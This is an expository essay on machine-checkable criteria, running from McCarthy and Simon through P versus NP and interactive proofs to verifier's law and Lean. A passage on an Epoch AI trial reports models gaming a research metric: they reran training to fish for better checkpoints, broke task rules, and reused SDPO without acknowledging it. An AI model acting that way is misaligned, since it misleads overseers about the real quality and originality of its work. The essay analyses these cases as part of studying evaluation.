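# Machine-checkable criteria for scientific theories, engineering plans and other open-ended work, and the limits of checking

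## Problems that come with a test

A machine-checkable criterion is a standard that a fixed procedure can apply to a piece of work without further human judgement. Arithmetic and formal logic have such criteria. In formal logic, for example, a program can check that each line of a proof follows from the ones before. Most work has no such criterion. People judge a scientific theory, a novel or the plan of a building partly by measures they could write down and partly for reasons they would struggle to put into words, and competent people disagree about the result. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) ran into this difference in the early 1950s, before most of them had thought of using programmable computers, because a problem-solving machine needs some way to recognise a solution.

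### McCarthy's definition

The American computer scientist John McCarthy, in *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (1956), called a problem well-defined if there is a test for proposed solutions. The test must confirm a right solution in a finite number of steps. McCarthy left open whether it must also reject a wrong one in a finite number of steps or may run forever without an answer.

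Some tests decide whether an answer is right. If the task is to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 91, anyone can multiply a proposed pair and answer yes or no. Other tests can merely confirm a right answer. Suppose the task is to find a computer program that runs for at least a million steps and then stops. The obvious test is to run the candidate. If it stops after two million steps, it passes. If it is still running after a year, it may be wrong or only slow, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell programs that will stop from programs that never will.

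McCarthy's title comes from restating the definition in terms of functions. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, and it can carry out any test that a mechanical procedure can. If f is the function that the test computes and r is the output that means "accepted", the problem is to find an input n such that f(n) = r. Solving it means inverting f, or working backwards from the wanted output to an input that produces it.

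A year earlier, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) had given a version of this definition in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which introduced the term "artificial intelligence". They described a well-defined problem as one where it is possible to test mechanically whether a proposed answer is valid. That wording suggests a test that always gives a yes or no, so the 1956 definition is broader. Neither version limits how long the test may take, and the time needed to check an answer compared with the time needed to find one later became a separate subject of study.

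### Trying every candidate

Given a test, a machine can find a solution to any well-defined problem that has one. Every text, drawing or program is a finite string of symbols, so the machine can number all the candidates and test them in order. This method is enough if the test decides every candidate. If the test only confirms correct candidates, it might run forever on the first wrong one, and McCarthy avoided this by interleaving the work. In one such scheme, the machine tests the first candidate for one step in round 1, the first two candidates for two steps each in round 2, and the first n candidates for n steps each in round n. If candidate 500 is right and its test takes 2,000 steps, the machine will find it in round 2,000, even if the tests of other candidates never finish.

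If no solution exists, the machine can go on searching forever, and McCarthy pointed out that no machine can determine in every case whether there is one. A test that always returns yes or no solves this problem only when the list of candidates is finite.

McCarthy thought the procedure useless in practice and compared it to looking for a proof by going through "all possible English essays". Marvin Minsky, a co-author of the Dartmouth proposal, adopted the definition in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), assuming that each problem comes with a systematic way to decide when a proposed solution is acceptable. He remarked that in one sense all such problems are trivial, since blind search would solve them eventually. But searching every path through the game of checkers involves some 10⁴⁰ choices of move, and searching every path through chess involves about 10¹²⁰. Minsky reckoned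 that the chess computation would take impossibly long even if all the particles in the galaxy were organised into one parallel computer running at the frequency of hard cosmic rays.

McCarthy attributed the trouble to the lack of any notion of partial success. A yes-or-no test doesn't show a searcher when it is close to a solution. In a 1982 commentary, he recalled that he had written the paper to clarify the meaning of "problem". Its definition has lasted much better than its method, which was to work backwards from the test alone, without general knowledge or facts about the subject. McCarthy recalled that this method had not looked promising to him even at the time.

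### A matter of degree

Herbert Simon, an economist and another founder of AI research, split the requirement in two. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) required a well structured problem to have a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanizable process for applying that criterion. This was the first of his six conditions. The others require, roughly, that one can represent all the possible states, moves and relevant knowledge in some defined space; that this representation captures the laws of nature with complete accuracy if the problem involves acting on the world; and that all of this takes only a practical amount of computation.

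Hardly any problem meets all six conditions. Finding a proof in formal logic satisfies the first once somebody builds a mechanical proof checker, but a person who finds the proof by analogy with another one has used knowledge from outside the original problem statement. In chess, the best move is perfectly definite in principle, but in practice a program has to maximise an approximate evaluation function, a formula that scores positions, and the move with the highest score may not be the one that wins. Chess programs are now far better than the ones in which Simon saw "modest ability", but the same gap between the score and the real goal exists in other subjects, where it can be worse. Simon therefore treated structure as a matter of degree. He wrote that it was not much of an exaggeration to say that there are no well structured problems, only ill structured ones that somebody has formalised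 for a problem solver.

Simon's main example was the design of a house. An architect who isn't using a standard plan starts with neither a definite criterion for testing a design nor a mechanical way to apply one. The client mentions some rooms and a budget. The possible materials range from reinforced concrete to ice and camel hides, so nobody could list the candidate designs in advance. Yet tests emerge as the work proceeds. When designing the heating, the architect remembers or looks up in a handbook that the system should keep the house at 70 degrees when it is 5 below zero outside, and that the walls lose heat at a certain rate. A program could test a heating design against these facts. Simon described the whole task as well structured in the small and ill structured in the large. He also recognized that the finished design may meet every requirement the architect remembers at the end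 but violate one from an earlier stage, and that some requirements may never come to mind.

Simon concluded that there is no real boundary between well structured and ill structured problems, and that machines would need no new kind of process to deal with the ill structured ones. The cognitive scientist Vinod Goel thought this conclusion was hasty. Goel (1992), in *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*, compared recordings of professionals thinking aloud as they designed things such as an automated post office with recordings of undergraduates thinking aloud as they solved a puzzle in which letters stand for digits (DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT). Overt deduction produced 41% of the puzzle solvers' statements and 1.3% of the designers'. The analysis covers only three designers and two puzzle solvers, so the percentages are weak evidence. Even a large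 difference would be consistent with Simon's view, because problems at opposite ends of a continuum can differ greatly.

Goel's stronger point is about where the test comes from. A puzzle's rules define it, so someone who moves a rook diagonally is not playing chess. But a client's requirements are negotiable, and an architect who is asked for a new house and persuades the client to renovate the old one is still designing. Designers also decide for themselves when to stop, based on personal preference, professional practice and the client's expectations. Simon's heating example fits this well enough, because the architect supplies the test. McCarthy's definition applies only after someone has supplied one.

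### Better and worse answers

McCarthy closed the 1956 paper by noting that not every worthwhile problem is well-defined. Some problems have more or less satisfactory answers, but no way to tell in a reasonable time whether a better one exists. Open-ended work is of this kind. It has many acceptable forms and no answer key, and people can often judge one piece of work better than another without having a test for when the work is finished. Goel wrote much the same about design, following Rittel and Webber, the planning theorists known for the idea of "wicked problems".

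The remark covers two different situations. In the first, a delivery firm can measure any proposed route to the metre, but with enough stops it may have no practical way to find out whether a shorter one exists. The firm can restore a test by setting a threshold, such as a route under 400 kilometres. In the second, as with a novel, there is no comparable measurement on which to set a threshold. Minsky considered a case in between, a comparator that picks the better of any two attempts. A comparator alone doesn't define a goal, but if its choices are consistent, so that A over B and B over C implies A over C, one can at least define progress and ask a machine to do the best it can in the time allowed.

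Current work on AI makes the same distinction. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) evaluates AI agents on 100 research tasks taken from real papers. Thirty have an explicit target, such as a number computable on held-out data or the best human result so far. The other 70 are open-ended. They have a human reference, but nothing in the agent's surroundings shows whether it is getting closer, which is the same lack of partial success that McCarthy described. All the tasks that ask for a mechanism or for the overturning of a consensus are open-ended, so an evaluation limited to tasks with a metric will leave those contributions out. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

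Open-ended work can succeed in one respect and fail in another. According to *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), evaluation has to keep validity, task completion and presentation quality separate rather than merge them into a single verdict. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that what counts as success depends on context, so a finite set of reference answers is not enough.

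People who build tests for AI agents now use a stricter version of McCarthy's definition. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), a guide that grew out of a widely used collection of computing tasks called Terminal Bench, calls a task verifiable if a program can check it and is almost certain both to catch errors and to accept correct solutions. "Make this game more fun" does not qualify. The task must also be well-specified. As a rough guide, two experts who read the description separately should write checkers that accept the same solutions. McCarthy did not need this second condition because he defined the problem by its test, so the test could not be wrong. Bercovich is concerned with someone who wants something, tries to describe it and then writes a test, and who may lose part of the meaning at either step.

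### A request for a bridge

In September 1996 the *Financial Times* and the London Borough of Southwark held a competition for a new footbridge across the Thames. It drew over 200 entries, according to Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an account by two engineers from Arup, the firm that engineered the winning design. The request was open-ended, since many different bridges would have served and there was no answer key. But some of its requirements came with tests. The bridge had to leave the river's navigation channel clear and stay within the St Paul's height restrictions.

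Each of those demands is a criterion, a stated standard for judging whether, or how far, a piece of work is acceptable. Once somebody writes the demands as coordinates and distances, leaving nothing to interpretation, they belong to a specification, a formal statement of what a solution must satisfy. A program can then compare the drawings with the specification.

Comfort is also a criterion, but it is harder to write down, so engineers usually use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality they want. American highway rules limit how far a bridge may sag under traffic to 1/800 of its span, or 1/1000 for urban bridges that pedestrians use (10 and 8 centimetres on an 80-metre span). *Improved Live Load Deflection Criteria for Steel Bridges* (Roeder, Barth and Bergman, 2002) traces the first limit to a study from the early 1930s, in which the bridges whose vibrations people found unacceptable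 had wooden plank decks and sagged by more than 1/800 of their span. The second limit dates from 1960 and was apparently introduced after a prominent woman complained that a vibrating bridge had woken her baby.

Roeder and his colleagues found that many bridges within the limit are likely to vibrate badly, while others that exceed it will feel fine. They also found that American states assume such different loads in the calculation that the strictest and loosest versions of the rule can differ by more than 1,000%. So the limit looks definite but fails Bercovich's test of the two experts, whether or not it measures comfort. Criterion, specification and proxy are names for what a standard does, so one standard can be all three. This inequality is a criterion because it decides acceptance, a specification because it is part of the formal requirements, and a proxy because it stands in for something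 else.

London's Millennium Bridge opened on 10 June 2000. With up to 2,000 people on it at a time, it swayed sideways so much that some of them held on to the balustrades, and it closed two days later. Its vertical movement was within normal limits, and *Introducing the Millennium Bridge*, a statement from the time of the closure, maintained that the design had more than met every applicable code. Pedestrians had unconsciously fallen into step with a slight sideways motion, which amplified it. Standard design checks did not cover this effect, so it is an example of Simon's requirement that never comes to mind. The engineers then had crowds walk across the deck, measured the movement, and found that the average sideways force from each walker was proportional to the bridge's sideways speed. This formula let them calculate how many pedestrians would cause excessive sway, and they proposed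 making such a check part of ordinary design.

Opening a bridge to the public is a test that can expose a bad bridge in an afternoon, but it can't confirm a good one, as McCarthy's purposes require. Any number of days without trouble would not be enough because, as the engineers warned, satisfactory behaviour below the critical crowd size is no guide to what happens above it.

Standards also differ in how people can convey them to somebody else or to a machine. Clearance over the navigation channel is programmable, meaning that someone can write the test as a procedure. The designers' aim of a "minimal" way to connect the two banks is statable. Another designer would understand it and could argue that a thick truss violates it, but the word "minimal" doesn't supply a procedure. Some of what makes a jury prefer one bridge to 200 others may be neither programmable nor statable, and a newcomer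 could learn it only by looking at many bridges alongside people who judge them well. A standard can move from one category to another. Before June 2000 nobody had a programmable test for dangerous sideways sway, but a few months of experiments produced one.

Machines can also learn standards from examples. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* (2026) describes how the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li used millions of small human judgements to build ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs with a target of 1,000 for every category. Researchers trained neural networks on the labels, and the networks learned to apply standards that nobody had written down, such as what makes a picture a picture of a violin. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), describes the general method as specifying an objective and searching the space of possible programs for one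 that performs well on it. In the Dartmouth proposal, McCarthy and his co-authors conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Learning from examples lets machines simulate some of those features without such a description.

A trained network is a fixed procedure that always returns an answer, so by McCarthy's definition it is a test that decides. But it may not test for what the people who supplied the labels had in mind. In 2015, researchers showed such a network pure static, and it classified the noise as a robin with more than 99.5% certainty. "Find an image that this network labels a robin" is a well-defined problem, and static solves it. A network trained on photographs of admired bridges would likewise turn "design a beautiful bridge" into a problem with a test, but someone would then have to look at the winning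 designs to find out which qualities the network was selecting for.

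## When checking a solution costs less than finding one

McCarthy's definition set no limit on how long a test could take, and a test that needs a thousand years is little better than none. Computer scientists later added a time limit, which let them ask precisely whether checking an answer takes less work than finding one.

### Short certificates

A checker, the program or procedure that applies a criterion to a proposed solution, is limited to polynomial time, which means its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. If it takes n³ steps on an input of n symbols, it takes a million steps on 100 symbols, and doubling the length multiplies the number of steps by eight. If it took 2ⁿ steps instead, it would take about 10³⁰ steps on 100 symbols, and each further symbol would double that number.

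P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers a program can confirm in polynomial time using a certificate, which is extra information supplied with the answer. More exactly, a problem is in NP if some polynomial p and checker V meet two conditions. When the answer for an input x of length n is yes, V accepts the pair (x, c) within p(n) steps for at least one certificate c no longer than p(n). When the answer is no, V rejects every certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself.

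The number 200,250,077 has a factor between 2 and 15,000, and 10,007 is a certificate of this. A checker confirms that 10,007 lies in the range and divides, getting 20,011 with no remainder. Without the certificate, someone trying the primes in order would reach 10,007 on the 1,230th division. The gap widens for longer numbers. Long division of a d-digit number takes at most about d² single-digit steps, so checking a factor of a 600-digit number takes at most about 360,000 steps. The smallest factor of such a number can have 300 digits, and trying the primes in order would then take more than 10²⁹⁵ divisions. Much faster methods of factoring exist, but nobody has published one for ordinary computers that runs in polynomial time.

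Factoring also has short certificates for the answer no. To show that 200,250,077 has no factor between 2 and 10,000, a prover (whoever is trying to convince the checker) can supply the full factorisation, 10,007 × 20,011. The checker multiplies the two numbers and tests that both are prime. Since every whole number has only one prime factorisation, there can be no factor between 2 and 10,000. Testing whether a number is prime is fast. According to MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021), three computer scientists in Kanpur showed in 2002 that primality testing is in P.

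For many other problems in NP, a "no" answer is much harder to support than a "yes". A delivery firm that has found a route under 400 kilometres can show it to anyone, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes how, in March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. Anyone with the map data could check it. By June, researchers had established that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was at most 69 units too long. Closing that gap, which confirmed that his route was the shortest, took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer.

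### Whether P equals NP

Finding a route within a given distance is an NP-complete problem, so a polynomial-time method that solved every case of it would yield one for every problem in NP, and P and NP would be the same class. Nobody has proved whether they are. The question was still open in late November, according to Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026), and Eurasia Review reported in early December that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for an answer, still listed it as unsolved.

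In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of its models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed about 25 years earlier. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* explains the hypothesis as the idea that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer, and reports that Impagliazzo and Paturi were helping to organise an independent review of the claims. The standard example is 3-SAT, where a long list of conditions must all be met, each by at least one of three alternatives. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Even if the hypothesis is false, 3-SAT need not be in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. A running time of 2 to the power √n, for instance, grows more slowly than any exponential and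 faster than any polynomial.

In November OpenAI and Anthropic released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture that is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It concerns expressions that are easy to define but take too many additions and multiplications to evaluate. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* notes that VP ≠ VNP does not imply P ≠ NP, though the methods may help to prove it. The article also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said that for the first time a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far away.

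Either answer to whether P = NP would have less bearing on practical work than the question's fame suggests. Axios notes that a proof that P = NP might not supply a usable method. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but already needs 10¹⁰⁰ steps for an input of ten symbols. A proof that P ≠ NP would mean that every fast method fails on some cases of an NP-complete problem, but the particular case someone needs to solve might not be one of them. The Swedish tour shows that people can solve very large cases exactly.

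### Questioning the prover

A certificate is a one-way message, but in 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff studied what a checker can confirm if it can also ask questions and make random choices. The best-known example, which Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson published in 1986, concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A ring of six points and a pair of separate triangles are not isomorphic, even though both have six points and six lines, with two lines meeting at each point.

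If two graphs are isomorphic, the relabelling is a short certificate, and the checker only has to compare the lines. If they are not, the prover has to rule out every relabelling, of which there are 720 for six points and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty. At the time, nobody knew of a short certificate that worked for every non-isomorphic pair.

In the protocol, the checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs. It shuffles the labels at random, sends the result to the prover and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover with enough computing power can compare the shuffled graph with both originals and will always answer correctly. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either one, so any answer is right with probability 1/2. If each round uses a fresh coin toss, a prover defending a false claim passes all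 k rounds with probability 2⁻ᵏ, which is one in 1,024 for ten rounds and about one in a million for twenty.

The checker never learns how to tell the graphs apart. It only needs to toss coins and shuffle labels, just as the host of a blind tasting can test whether a guest can distinguish two wines even if the host can't. Besides the small chance of error, this method has another drawback. A certificate is convincing to anyone who reads it, but a record of these questions and answers is convincing only to someone who trusts that the coin tosses were random and secret.

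IP is the class of problems that checkers can handle in this way. The checker runs in polynomial time, and the prover may have unlimited computing power. If the answer is yes, some prover must be able to make the checker accept with probability at least 2/3. If the answer is no, the checker must reject with probability at least 2/3, whatever the prover does. Repeating the exchange makes the error arbitrarily small. In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE contains all of NP and is widely thought to be much larger. One problem in PSPACE is whether the first player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves. A written winning strategy might need a reply to every possible line of play, which is too much for a checker to read.

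Shamir built on a technique by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan that replaces a very large calculation with a few spot checks. Suppose the prover claims that a formula with n yes-or-no variables is true for exactly S of the 2ⁿ combinations of their values.

1. The checker rewrites the formula as a polynomial g that equals 1 for each combination that makes the formula true and 0 for each of the others. The claim is now that the values of g add up to S.
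2. The prover sends a polynomial h in one variable, supposedly the sum of g over all the variables except the first.
3. The checker confirms that h(0) + h(1) = S, picks a random number r and asks the prover to justify the value h(r). This is a claim of the same form with one variable fewer.
4. After n rounds no variables remain, and the checker calculates g for itself at a single point.

If S is wrong, the prover must send a wrong h to pass step 3. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at at most d points, so if the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, the random r hits one of those points with probability at most d/p. Over all rounds, a false claim survives with probability at most nd/p. With 100 variables, degree 300 and a prime near 10¹⁸, this bound is about one in 33 trillion.

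The theorem greatly extends what a weak checker can confirm, but an honest prover may have to do an astronomical amount of work. The method also requires someone to first turn the claim into an exact formula.

### Wentworth's objection

In a 2022 online essay, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that P ≠ NP would not show that checking is generally easier than generating. NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP would support at most the claim that checking is easier than generating among those problems. Many people draw the general lesson from P and NP, and Wentworth wrote that the intuition comes from thinking about problems in NP, such as solving equations or guessing passwords.

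Wentworth then gave an example in which checking a solution is harder than finding one. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as a single line that prints a word. But Turing proved that no general procedure can decide whether any given program halts. Even short programs can be hard to judge. For example, a program that goes through the even numbers above 2 and stops when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes will halt only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and remains unproven, is false.

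The premises are correct, but the example compares two different tasks. The writer chooses which program to write, while the checker must handle any program it is given. One commenter noted that if both must answer the same yes-or-no question, and the checker may use any valid kind of certificate, then checking can't be harder than solving, because the checker can always solve the problem itself. This is also why P is contained in NP.

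A writer can produce a number with exactly two prime factors, such as 200,250,077, with one multiplication. Someone who receives only the product and has to confirm that it has this property faces the problem of factoring it. But the writer already knows the factors, and sharing them makes the check easy. Someone who writes a program likewise often knows why it halts and can supply the reason. Much of the apparent difference between generating and checking in these examples therefore depends on who holds the certificate, which is the pair of factors in the first case and the reason for halting in the second.

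Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that most people's intuition that checking is easier comes from everyday experience rather than from NP. He noted that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. If he asked for a program that halts and got one that was impossible to judge, he would send it back and ask for another. He compared this with ordering a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall. It would be hard to confirm that a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies, but the customer can ask for a taller one.

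Wentworth answered that checking becomes difficult when someone is trying to fool the checker. A deceiver will look for a solution whose flaw the checker misses, so the checker has to get every possible input right. He thought it easier to write secure software than to verify that software is secure. He also thought that papers are easy to review only because nobody expects reviewers to find every error, and that almost no one would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence.

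Christiano answered that under the same penalty nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that a meaningful chance of catching a cheat is enough for delegating work. He agreed that verifying arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. But he argued that a correct claim of a flaw is usually easy to confirm, so people could use AI systems to point out the flaws in each other's work. He asked for an example of a vulnerability that is really hard to confirm even after someone has claimed it exists. Wentworth replied that a lack of known examples is very weak evidence, because people would usually fail to notice such cases even if they were common. Christiano answered that software claims can be settled independently, because whoever claims to have found a vulnerability can carry out the attack. He had also looked at results from a contest for programs that seem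 innocent but misbehave on purpose, and he thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

Their disagreement becomes smaller if we separate finding flaws, where Christiano is right, from certifying their absence in work that the checker didn't choose, where Wentworth is right. "This program has a vulnerability" is true if at least one input breaks the program, and that input is a certificate. "This program has no vulnerability" is a claim about every input, like the claim that no shorter route through Sweden exists, and it may have no short certificate. Another commenter objected that a team can keep finding and fixing problems without ever having reason to trust a clean report.

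Sending back work that is hard to check is a good policy when there are many acceptable solutions and some are easy to check. For example, websites often accept comments in a simple markup language instead of raw HTML, because it is hard to confirm that arbitrary HTML is harmless. This also excludes harmless HTML that would have been useful. The policy helps little when every solution is hard to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli. Proposing it takes a moment, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years, and asking for a different diet would not shorten the trial.

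In a later essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth's best guess was that he and Christiano differ about AI because they disagree about how easy checking is. He wrote that if solutions are generally easy to check, delegation is viable in a deep and general sense. One commenter objected that "checking is easy" and "checking is easier than generating" are separate claims. A buyer may overlook a refrigerator's hidden defects, yet noticing them could still be easier than building a better refrigerator. The comparison can therefore hold even when checkers miss defects, which is little reassurance to someone who has delegated a task where one missed defect would be a disaster.

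### Wei's five conditions

Wei is concerned with what checking does for the training of AI. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a checker scores them, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Wei argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how far the task has five properties:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what good solutions are.
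- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: a machine can check many solutions at once.
- Low noise: the result of the check corresponds as closely as possible to the quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

Wei calls this "verifier's law" and adds that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to check. Wei reasons that a neural network learns most when it can make many small adjustments, each based on a lot of information. The fifth property provides the measure of partial success that McCarthy found missing. Wei concedes that most benchmarks lack this property because they mark each answer right or wrong, but notes that the marks can be averaged over many problems. The average gives a graded score for the model, but not for any single attempt.

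The list may also be incomplete. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that current methods learn from one number per attempt, although many checkable environments also return text, such as a runtime error, that explains why the attempt failed. It introduces SDPO, a training technique that turns this text into a much more detailed learning signal. Two tasks could therefore have all five of Wei's properties to the same degree and still differ in how much a model can learn from each failure.

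These properties of a task can change. An answer key makes a maths problem trivial to check, and thorough tests make a programming exercise quick to check. The difficulty of checking also depends heavily on what the check covers. Wei says that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to code, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works. But a layperson who clicks through the site will learn very little about whether a stranger can read other people's private messages.

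As evidence for the law, Wei observes that most proposed benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved them so far. Computer-checked proofs found with AI, including the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, fit this pattern. But Wei also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, almost all the tasks on record are checkable, and AI's success on them can't show that it does worse on tasks that are hard to check, which the law also implies.

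### A task with a score

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a trial in which models fell short even though success was measurable. The research group Epoch AI asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial, general training. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. The technique had to beat a strong existing method, and its improvement was compared with what human researchers had achieved with SDPO, a technique neither model had seen.

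On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gains. But its method made training much slower, and part of it broke the rules. The figure fell to 15% when only the permitted part was counted and running times were similar, and even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and their records show that they recognised what they were doing. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training).

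This result is better evidence against the looser belief that current models can do any task with a metric than it is against Wei's law. The task had a metric, but it lacked some of the five properties. Each score required a training run rather than a few seconds, which limited how many ideas the models could try, and the scores were noisy enough for a useless method to look good by luck. The metric also didn't measure novelty, so people had to read the work to find out that Sol had borrowed its ideas. In addition, Wei's law is about training AI on a task, while Epoch gave a single research problem to models that were already trained.

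Owen and Bye concluded that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. Newer models still didn't fully solve the task, even though they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique and gave up after several negative experiments. Owen and Bye also noted that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

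### A task without one

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when data in tables has changed in character. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as if reviewing for a leading AI conference.

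Both papers failed clearly, with overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agent completed all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected it to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve. Its research judgement was much worse. The agent started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the human authors', but discarded them after weak tests on small datasets. In the personas project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

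Wei's conditions would predict this division, since a crashed program gives an immediate and unambiguous signal and a badly chosen dataset does not. But this isn't a clean test, because the two parts of the work also differ in how much practice material exists and how long a mistake takes to show. The sample is only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software failed in nearly all the same ways, which makes it less likely that a fault in the first set-up caused the failures.

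The trial also bears on whether checking research is easier than doing it. The agent could send its drafts to a copy of the model acting as a referee, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The referee's final reviews contained many of the human experts' main criticisms, mixed with minor complaints, but the agent responded by adding caveats rather than changing course. Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign that models can judge research better than they can produce it. They also acknowledge a weakness in this inference, since both papers deserved rejection and a referee that rejected everything would have had the same record. A test of whether the referee can recognise quality would need to include good papers as well.

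Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. In 2014 and again in 2021, two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same submissions. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. Conference review falls short of Wei's conditions because it is slow and noisy, and because reviewers don't generally agree on what is good. For this reason, Kirgis and colleagues chose graders who had spent months on the same question, but this made checking so demanding that the study was limited to two papers.

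Kapoor and colleagues cite this trial when they say the gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks is growing. The evidence for a gap is reasonable but not independent, since all three of them also co-authored the study. The evidence that it is growing is weaker. Performance on checkable tasks has risen quickly, but showing that open-ended research has fallen further behind requires grades from more than one point in time. The more recent *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers a different kind of work. Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own operations, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their research trials regularly with newer models, which would allow a comparison over time.

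## What a proof checker certifies

A formal proof is a finite sequence of statements in an exact language, ending with the theorem. Each statement must either be an axiom, which the system accepts without proof, or follow from two earlier statements, A and "if A then B", which together permit B. For example, "6 is even" and "if 6 is even, then 36 is even" permit "36 is even". *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) credits this definition, which is about a hundred years old, to the mathematician David Hilbert. Two committees of expert referees can disagree about the same research paper, but two correct programs that check the same formal proof will always agree, because every step either follows a fixed rule or breaks it.

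Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, knows of no mathematician who has tried to publish a proof in this form. Published proofs leave out steps that a trained reader can supply, so only such a reader can check them. A proof assistant is software that can do the checking instead. Someone writes the argument in a formal language, and the software fills in routine details and tests every step. Lean, which Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to verify computer programs, is the proof assistant that mathematicians and AI companies now use most publicly, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

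### Proofs as terms

Programming languages sort data into types, such as whole numbers and text, and a function that takes a number will not accept text. Lean extends this idea to mathematics by treating each proposition as a type whose members are its proofs. To prove a proposition, one writes an expression, called a term, of that type. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so using Hilbert's rule means applying that function to a proof of A. A proof that every whole number has some property is a function that takes any whole number and returns a proof for that number.

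Here is a complete Lean theorem. It states that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true.

```
theorem swap_and (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The part before `:=` is the statement, and the part after it is the proof. The letter h names a given proof of "P and Q". Checking is the job of the kernel, the small part of Lean that has to be trusted, and it goes through the term piece by piece:

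1. It confirms that the statement makes sense, which requires P and Q to be propositions.
2. Since h has the type P ∧ Q, its right half, `h.right`, has the type Q, and its left half, `h.left`, has the type P.
3. `And.intro` takes a proof of one proposition and a proof of another and returns a proof of both, in that order. Applied to these two halves, it gives a term of type Q ∧ P.
4. This matches the type in the statement, so the kernel accepts the theorem, and later proofs may use it.

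If the author had written the halves in the other order, the term would have had the type P ∧ Q, and the kernel would have rejected it.

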